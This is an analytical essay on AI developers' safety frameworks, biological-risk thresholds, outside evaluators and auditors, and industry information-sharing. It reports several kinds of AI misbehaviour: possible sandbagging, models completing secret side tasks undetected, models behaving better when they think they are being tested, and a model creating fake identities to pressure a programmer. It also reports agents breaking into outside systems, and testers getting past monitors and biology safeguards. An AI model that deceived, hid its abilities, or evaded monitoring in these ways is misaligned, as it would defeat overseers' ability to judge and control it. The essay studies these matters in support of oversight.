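OpenAI's two levels, High and Critical, differ in when safeguards must be ready. A model at High significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must protect against that before release. A model at Critical could create an unprecedented kind of threat, so OpenAI needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to sell the model.

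The three companies have much the same worry about biology, that a model could help people with modest skills or resources build a weapon. They measure that help against different baselines. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for its higher weapons threshold, uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline in the past is sensible because, if a company compared each model only with the previous one, every increase would look small, and enough small increases could add up to a dangerous one without anyone raising an alarm.

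The companies differ most on cyberattacks, for which Anthropic's policy sets no threshold. Earlier versions kept cyber operations under assessment, and Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the February 2026 rewrite removed them without explanation. Anthropic still tests its models' cyber abilities and publishes the results. Its best-known decision to hold back a model was to restrict access to Claude Mythos Preview because of those abilities, but its framework did not require it to do so.

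### What Anthropic promises whatever its rivals do

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic argues that a careful developer that stops alone may lose its place to a careless one, and it dropped its pause commitment for that reason. This is the same collective action problem that Alder and Birch faced.

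Anthropic promises to keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as they are now, whatever its rivals do. These include classifiers, checks on customers who need an exemption, rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, and security against theft. If a model crosses the threshold for helping to create new kinds of weapons, the company will extend the protections to more kinds of requests and tell policymakers which threats worry it most. For misaligned AI, it mainly promises to disclose how its models behave and how staff monitor them. Once AI can automate research, Anthropic will log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious conduct by staff or models.

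The recommendations for the whole industry are more demanding because they are defined by results. Under them, a developer should make a strong argument that its models won't make users, or thieves who steal the weights, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For the most dangerous models, that would probably require security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing the weights. Anthropic doesn't commit to reaching that level unilaterally, so it could complete every security project it has promised and still be unable to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

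Some of Anthropic's promises depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that can automate research, it will delay until it can make a strong argument for safety or loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their precautions and delay for as long as that takes. If a single competitor has a better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

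Alder could make Birch the same offer, to be careful if Birch is. That might be enough to stop a race between two companies that could see into each other's data centres. But Anthropic promises to match its competitors only if it has strong evidence about all of those at the frontier, so one secretive rival is enough to keep the promise from ever applying.

Anthropic offers more disclosure to partly compensate. A system card describes one model, while a Risk Report covers all of the company's public models and any unreleased ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The company must say when it thinks a risk is high in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. It must also disclose where its practice has departed from the previous report.

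Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents its argument about misalignment as a chain of claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong. That summer, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had left it less certain. Outsiders can learn little from a one-word change, but they can see that the company changed its assessment, and why.

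The Frontier Safety Roadmap is Anthropic's public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says these are not hard commitments, but it grades its own progress in public. In April, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had met two of the goals by launching its planned research projects on unusually strong security and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Both goals were about starting or studying something, so a company could meet them without yet making anyone safer. Anthropic then replaced the goal of launching the security projects with more detailed goals for the projects themselves, which should make its next grades more informative.

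Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, but the Roadmap and the Risk Reports improved their opinion of it. They still point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out. The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if a model has crossed the research threshold and the public version of the report omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review.

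### A biology decision from test to release

Over ten weeks in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had to decide three times whether its newest model could help someone create a new biological or chemical weapon. The models were Claude Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic has two thresholds in this area. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic already treated its recent models as having crossed it, partly as a precaution. A model crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic has in mind experts who number perhaps a few hundred worldwide, and weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

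The fullest results are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Experts in biology and chemical defence tried to plan attacks with the model's help, then rated its usefulness from 0 to 4, where 2 meant that it saved an expert meaningful time and 4 that it matched a world-leading specialist. No expert gave it a 4, and the biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third chemist gave it 0.

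Another exercise measured similar skills on a harmless task. Teams that paired biologists with experts in using language models had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered fungus. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had only general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This result is worrying because CB-2 is about whether a model can replace specialists. The specialists did have a small advantage because they noticed problems that the model had missed, such as a conflict between several resistance genes in a plan.

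Some automated tests had numerical benchmarks, though these were for CB-1. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. It scored 0.58 on virology questions that included images, where human experts averaged 0.22. It did poorly at designing DNA fragments that would get past screening by companies that make DNA to order, meeting every criterion for one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic doubts that this last test is a good indicator of real-world success and plans to drop it.

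Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model had not crossed CB-2. The model produced few new ideas and showed poor strategic judgment. It was too optimistic about its plans until someone challenged it, and it made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Even so, Anthropic applied the expanded biology safeguards it had introduced for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which blocks much of advanced biology, to the general public, but only vetted organisations could apply for Mythos 5.1.

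Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same decision, largely by comparing the new model with Mythos 5.1. The two differed only modestly, and Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic applied the same expanded safeguards. This comparison saves time and is reasonable when two models are so similar, but a mistake about Mythos 5.1 would have carried over to Opus 5.5.

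*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. No plan that a team produced with a model scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their plans without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Anthropic again found poor judgment about which ideas were new and which details mattered, and again decided that the model had not crossed CB-2. It offered the safeguarded version to everyone and the other version to organisations that pass its checks (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

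Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but reasonably wanted to know what higher number would have changed it. The time saved had nearly doubled in seven weeks, and readers of the results can't tell whether 30 days would have been too many.

In Anthropic's defence, it applied the expanded safeguards even to models that it judged to be below CB-2, which limited the damage if its judgment was wrong. Those safeguards also block legitimate scientists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, though it still barred sensitive work in fields such as virology and toxicology. A company that errs on the side of caution will regularly face pressure from paying customers to loosen its safeguards.

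### Scores against older industries

One company's careful decision is weak evidence about the other frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed all twelve for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

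The criteria fall into four groups. In the table, "best of all twelve" is the score a company would get if it copied the strongest commitment any of the twelve companies had made on each criterion.

| Group | What it covers | Median | Best of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a tolerable level of risk and measures for it | 17% | 39% |
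| Risk treatment | Choosing safeguards and checking that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who challenges and who audits | 20% | 75% |

Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed. None reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. AI developers tend to write that a risk must be "acceptable" without giving a figure, whereas an airline regulator can state an acceptable rate of fatal accidents. Plans for the loss of control over an AI system were also thin, and often described research a company hoped to do rather than safeguards it had.

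Developers can fairly reply that the first AI safety framework appeared only in 2023, while nuclear engineers have decades of operating records. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. Anthropic made a similar point in 2024, when it stopped requiring a fixed safety margin in its tests because nobody yet knew how to predict one with confidence.

This reply is convincing for some of the scores, such as risk analysis. A company that combined the best commitments of all twelve would score only 39 per cent there, which suggests that the methods don't exist yet. The reply is much less convincing for governance, where the median score is 20 per cent and a company could reach 75 per cent by copying its peers. Only four of the twelve frameworks mentioned anything like an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Neither requires a scientific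 breakthrough. Across all the criteria, a company that copied the best existing commitments would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

Being new is also a weaker excuse if the first serious accident could be irreversible. Aviation became safe partly by investigating crashes, and Stelling and colleagues argue that AI developers may not get the same chance to learn from accidents.

The scores have limits. The study graded what companies had written, so it would underrate a developer with good practices and a short document, and overrate one that wrote well and did nothing. It also mostly checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. And it predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, which added Risk Reports and weakened other promises, so the 34 per cent is not a grade for the current version. Still, what the documents say matters more now that laws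 in California and the European Union refer to them.

### Where frameworks fail

A company can more easily argue that a model has not crossed a threshold when the threshold is vague, and it can also change the wording. In February 2026, a model met Anthropic's threshold for new weapons if it could "significantly help" groups such as moderately funded teams with expert members. On 26 May, two days before publishing the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the company changed the threshold to require that a model could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the new threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before. It added that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is close to the February wording.

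The February version of the threshold counted only weapons far more destructive than COVID-19, while the present one also includes weapons about as destructive. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a post on LessWrong, is therefore not quite right to call the new threshold "strictly harder" to cross. Anthropic also recorded the change publicly and used stronger safeguards anyway. But a company that rewrites a threshold shortly before its models come close to it will struggle to persuade outsiders that the timing was innocent.

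The threshold for automated research has been even harder to define. Anthropic now considers it crossed if AI could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold (3 × 3), and doubling the pace would require an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year. To apply the test, Anthropic has to estimate how fast it would have advanced without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

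Mythos 5.2 shows how much can depend on such an estimate. METR (2026) tested the model before release and thought it probably could not fully automate AI research, though it was uncertain. A separate METR report estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times. Mowshowitz cites that estimate and disputes Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed the threshold. The threshold is a doubling of overall progress, which is not the same as doubling the speed of research, so the two numbers do not have to match. But the difference between 1.9 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate, and if a framework requires major safeguards only once a model crosses such a threshold, the same dispute will arise with every release.

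Tests can also miss some of a model's abilities. In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. In the biology tests of Mythos 5.1, even the version without safety training refused or underperformed on a small share of tasks.

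A model might one day hide an ability on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1, but the model was among the best the company had tested at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected. As models get better at this, finding no sandbagging becomes weaker evidence that none occurred.

More varied tests would help. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the newest automated test for CB-2, in which models design RNA sequences, dated from May. It urges Anthropic to develop new tests with outsiders, run more trials with people and commission independent risk assessments. Mowshowitz doubts that current methods would predict a sudden jump in ability.

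A framework built around release dates also starts too late, because a model can do harm during testing, as the break-ins of 2026 showed. Developers give new models to their own staff first, often with fewer restrictions and with access to the company's code. METR was already recording observations about Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the model's public release.

OpenAI's Critical level partly covers this period, because it requires safeguards during development. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed. The 30 days start at that determination, not when staff begin using the model, so a slow assessment delays the warning. A check before internal use is more valuable. In February 2026, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing the alignment of Claude Mythos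 Preview before letting staff use it, the first time it had done such a review. A day is short, but the review took place before the model had access to the company's systems.

Many frameworks give the executives who apply them a lot of discretion. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final say. At Anthropic, the two executives who approve the risk assessments also propose changes to the thresholds, and the board approves those changes after consulting the trust.

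Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could oblige it to adopt very expensive safeguards or to pause. Weaker consequences reduce that temptation but also the protection. A board could instead keep the consequences and make the threshold harder to evade. Executives would write down before testing starts which results would change their decision, and someone who does not report to them would compare the actual results with what they wrote.

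## Outside evaluators and auditors

Even a company that writes down in advance which results would change its decision can find reasons to excuse a bad result. Outsiders with no stake in a release should be harder to persuade, and the leading developers now promise to give some of them access.

### Testing a model and checking a company

An *outside evaluator* is independent of the developer and tests its models or reviews its evidence about them. An *outside auditor* checks whether the company follows its own stated rules. Suppose Alder, the invented developer that worries about attacks on power grids, promises that before its staff use a new model, it will test whether the model can write code for such attacks. An evaluator would try to find out whether the newest model can write that code. An auditor would look for dated test results and check whether anyone had used the model before the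 results were in. Alder could follow every rule and still release a dangerous model because its tests were poor, or it could skip a promised test on a model that turns out to be harmless.

An evaluator assesses what a model can do or how risky it is. This requires access to the model, preferably including a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, and enough time and computing power to test it properly. An auditor judges which promises the company kept, and needs decision records, incident reports, logs and conversations with staff. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

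When a company disagrees with an outside evaluator or auditor, the company usually gets its way. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, outsiders at most developers can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. Auditors have a slight advantage over evaluators, because a company can dispute an estimate of risk much more easily than a record showing that a test took place a week late. A contract could strengthen both by requiring executives to answer each objection in writing and send the exchange to the board before a release.

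### Forms of access

| Form of access | What an outsider can learn | What an outsider may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a public product | How it behaves with its safeguards on | Unreleased models, and abilities that the safeguards block |
| Testing a model before release | What it can do, sometimes with safeguards off | How staff have already used it, and whether the results changed any decision |
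| Reviewing internal evidence | How the company reached its conclusions | Anything the company chooses not to share |
| Working inside the company | How staff train, test and use models from day to day | Work outside the agreed scope |

Outside evaluators can test a public product without anyone's permission, and they can find things that employees would not see. Krywko describes research by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, which found that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to. The models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed the user worked for an AI developer. The effects were small on average, but they suggest that a company's own testers may see a slightly better-behaved model than its customers do.

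The UK AI Security Institute, a taxpayer-funded government body, tests models before and after release. It does not need developers' fees, but no British law requires developers to give it access. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, concluded that its testers could get past the safeguards of every system they had tried, but that some safeguards were improving quickly. For requests about biological weapons, testers took about 10 minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. A developer's system card rarely offers such comparisons because it covers only that developer's models.

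Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the finished model could not have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, adds that many risks depend as much on the developer's procedures as on the model. For example, monitoring software is ineffective unless it covers every place where staff run agents.

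According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting systems in use, but METR had not verified this, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes. Checking the repairs would be a job for an auditor, and would probably take much less than three weeks.

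### What METR concluded about Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's internal evidence several times since 2025. In its first review, it used existing company documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

A later review shows why an outsider should judge the argument as well as the conclusion. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence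 alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and published one review of the original text and another anticipating the changes.

METR's next review of the subject was more uncomfortable for Anthropic. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, the company called it plausible that it had exceeded that factor (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's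 early warning threshold. It also found that the public report understated the acceleration overall (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

METR published this review alongside a broader study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It mainly measured the growth of Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks.

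METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If progress has doubled, that share would mean AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level (1 + 0.8 × 1), a little short of the doubling in Anthropic's threshold.

Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research would make the race worse, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who serves as its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check.

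METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether METR's findings depended on that material. Without that right, readers might have assumed that the published evidence was complete. A company could go further by letting a second body, such as the UK institute, read the full version and say publicly whether it supports the conclusions.

Anthropic also controlled part of the study's scope. According to Bot Mutiny, the company dropped a planned check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would have covered how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, which would have helped outsiders judge whether the company was following its stated priorities.

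### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September, in the essay that called for slower AI progress, Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic permanently. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that they would have the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without its editorial control. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, adds that Anthropic would give them desks and badges. The evaluators could publish their main findings on risks, incidents and practices, and on any access the company had refused.

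Anthropic kept the right to redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. "Proprietary" could cover a lot. METR's study of the pace of research, which began a month before the promise, shows how a company can leave an outsider's conclusions unchanged but remove most of the evidence behind them.

Sam Altman promised the same access at OpenAI. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expressed support, but Rosenbacke and colleagues report no such commitment from either.

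| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Promise in September | Permanent, employee-level access | The same first step |
| Public announcement of the arrangements | 15 October | 16 November |
| Outsiders | METR, with six staff on site; SecureBio and Accenture also engaged | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Length | Permanent, under the September promise | A pilot: four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
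| Access | Comparable to an employee's | Limited to agreed areas in Apollo's case |
| Publication | METR publishes its results; Anthropic can require some redactions | Apollo publishes reports and can explain the limits of its access |

Anthropic has done more to carry out its promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's team had started work and that the company was in early discussions with Hugging Face, one of the organisations its rival's agents had broken into. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that METR's staff received company equipment and can use internal tools. But this access is less than two months old, and it will mean more once METR has published findings that Anthropic did not want published.

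OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will look for signs that OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors, during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out procedures for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and delaying publication.

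Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot may satisfy the weaker White House accord, whose signatories have until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

The criticism is fair, because a four-month visit with limited access is neither permanent nor employee-level. A pilot is still a sensible way to begin, and these assessors can investigate things outsiders could not study from public products. OpenAI should be judged on whether it extends their stay and widens their access when the pilots end. Almost everything both companies have arranged so far is evaluation rather than auditing. Anthropic expects its embedded evaluators to verify that it keeps its safety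 commitments, which is an auditor's task. But neither company has yet published an outsider's verdict on whether it followed its whole safety framework.

### When the company chooses and pays

An auditor that depends on a company for income has a reason to please it. Without lying, the auditor can accept a doubtful explanation, choose an easier test or describe a broken rule as an area for improvement. Competition among auditors makes the problem worse, because a company that dislikes strict findings can hire someone more lenient next year.

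METR avoids the most obvious form of this conflict. It says it is funded by donations, refuses payment from AI companies and does not accept donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models. It also depends on the companies' permission to do its work, and acknowledged in November that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One member of the team that studied Anthropic had received and declined a job offer there. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

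Accenture's independence is harder to judge. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Accenture's specialist AI business will test models and their safeguards, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture is also a consulting firm that helps companies adopt AI. In December 2025 it agreed with Anthropic to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude and to sell services built on it. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. A firm as large as Accenture would survive losing Anthropic's business, but the people running that partnership might not welcome a damning report.

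Working inside a company also creates a social conflict. Chiodo fears that evaluators who go out for drinks with the staff on Fridays will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". One remedy is to rotate evaluators between companies and have colleagues who have never worked on site review their findings. However, each new evaluator may need weeks to learn how the company works.

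### An experiment with pollution auditors

A study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat offers unusually strong evidence about who should choose and pay an auditor. The state required heavily polluting plants to have outside auditors measure their emissions and report to the pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the regulator, that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

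In the treatment group, plants no longer picked their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, so an auditor could not win more work by being lenient. Engineers then repeated a random sample of the readings. In the second year, auditors with more accurate readings earned more.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust in the air), but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that the terms of the job mattered more than the auditor's honesty.

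The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. The experiment introduced the changes together, so it cannot show how much random assignment would have achieved without the new payments or the repeat measurements.

Much of this design could work for AI audits. Developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign auditors from an approved list. A second team could repeat a sample of the checks without warning. For example, it could request the records behind ten release decisions and compare them with the auditor's account. Anthropic has proposed something similar for future law. The Decoder reports that under Anthropic's plan, evaluators would have no financial ties to developers, and a system for rating and assigning them would prevent "evaluator shopping".

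The design works less well for evaluators who judge how dangerous a model is. An engineer can check a chimney reading by repeating the measurement, but two competent teams may disagree in good faith about whether a model could help build a new weapon. It may take years to learn which team was right, so paying evaluators for accuracy would be hard. A fund could still pay for two independent assessments of the most important questions and publish the differences.

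Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and a regulator that could order them to close. There are only a few frontier AI developers, whose secrets a randomly chosen auditor might pass to a rival. Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because plant owners had reason to fear how the regulator would respond. At an AI developer, a similar report may reach only the executives who already knew about the problem, unless the auditor can publish it or the board is willing to act on it.

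### Are there enough qualified auditors?

Sceptics reply that the necessary auditors and standards do not yet exist. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team, because people cannot audit a role they do not understand. METR, which both Anthropic and OpenAI now rely on, lists fewer than 30 technical staff. Anthropic admits that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

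Evaluators also need standards for their own conduct. A badly contained test can harm people who never agreed to take part, and an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target for attackers. Anthropic said that during a test by the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real programmer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations found no evidence of real-world harm. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

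The reply is that steady demand for audits would create the supply. Few people will train for a profession with only a handful of customers, and few investors will pay for testing equipment that a company might stop using next year. Amodei therefore wants frontier developers to engage at least one qualified evaluator, while governments and industry set standards and secure funding. METR has already raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest far larger sums.

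This argument is persuasive about the number of auditors but less so about their quality. Gujarat had steady demand and a working market of auditors, but the auditors gave their customers the readings they wanted, just under the limit. If developers create the demand but still choose their auditors, they may get a large profession that is good at reassuring them. The rules on how auditors are chosen and paid therefore need to come early, before audit firms have built their businesses around keeping particular clients.

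The shortage also hinders auditing less than evaluation. Few people can judge whether a model can replace a leading virologist, but many more can check whether a company ran the tests it promised before release and whether anyone told the board the results. Experienced auditors from banking or aviation could do much of that work now with the help of a few AI specialists, using the developer's published framework as a list of promises to check.

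## Industry bodies, shared information and competition law

Rival developers would have to cooperate to set up a common fund for auditors or agree on what auditors should check. They already work together on some safety problems, mostly through one *industry body*, an organisation that companies in the same industry use to share information or agree on practices. In September 2026 their leaders also began to talk about slowing down together, which US competition law may forbid.

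### What rivals can do together

Some precautions achieve little unless several companies take them. Suppose one AI company, Alder, discovers a way of wording requests that gets dangerous answers past its safeguards. The same wording may well work on the model of another company, Birch, so a criminal could switch to that model once Alder has fixed the problem. Alder protects the public much better if it also warns Birch.

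Companies can also agree on how to test their models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each use a different baseline to measure how much a model helps with biological weapons, which makes their results hard to compare. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the findings. A rival has its own reasons to find fault, but is less likely than the developer to excuse a bad result.

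Developers could also fund research jointly. A trial of how much a model helps novices in a laboratory is expensive, and every developer can use the findings whoever pays, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Sharing the cost removes that reason. A shared minimum standard similarly makes it easier to take precautions, because a careful company no longer loses customers to one that skips the same tests. But a minimum acceptable to every member may require little more than the least careful one already does.

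*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks, but that fear of competition law may deter companies from cooperating even when the benefits can be shown.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum is a member-funded non-profit that aims to identify good practice, advance research on AI safety and help companies share information with one another and with outsiders. In May 2026 it still had the same six members, which did not include SpaceX or any Chinese developer.

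In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information: ways to break or bypass a model's safeguards, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses for what members receive, all limited to safety and security, such as designing tests or repairing their own systems. These limits give Alder some assurance that Birch won't use a warning to improve or advertise its own products.

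The Forum mainly publishes technical guidance, including briefs on how to set capability thresholds and how to report biological safety tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members have also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance for requests that could come from either a scientist or an attacker. The Forum's AI Safety Fund, which pays for outside research, started in October 2023 with just over $10 million from the founding companies and several philanthropists. METR raised commitments for about seven times that amount in six months of 2026.

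Outsiders can see the rules for sharing but very little of what members share. The Forum reports that the exchange has led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but does not say how many warnings members sent, which companies sent them or how quickly anyone acted. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that a company may not be free to disclose what it has shared with others. They also found that the Forum's six members had the six highest scores among the 16 companies that signed the White House's 2023 voluntary commitments. This could be because membership helps, or because large companies with big safety teams are the ones that join.

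Each year, the Forum could publish the number of warnings, the number that led to a repair and the typical delay, without revealing any weakness. A board could use these figures to ask why its company sent no warnings.

The Partnership on AI, founded in 2016, has a much broader membership that includes charities, universities and news organisations as well as technology companies. People who might be harmed by a system can therefore comment on guidance before it is published. But taking part does not guarantee influence. Access Now, a digital rights group, left in 2020 because it had not found that the Partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes. A broad membership is also unsuitable for sharing attack methods that work, which is a good reason to have both broad and narrow bodies.

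### How a warning travels, and where it stops

The Forum has not published the history of any individual warning, but its rules suggest how one would be passed on. Suppose one of Alder's testers finds a general method of bypassing the classifier that blocks questions about biological weapons.

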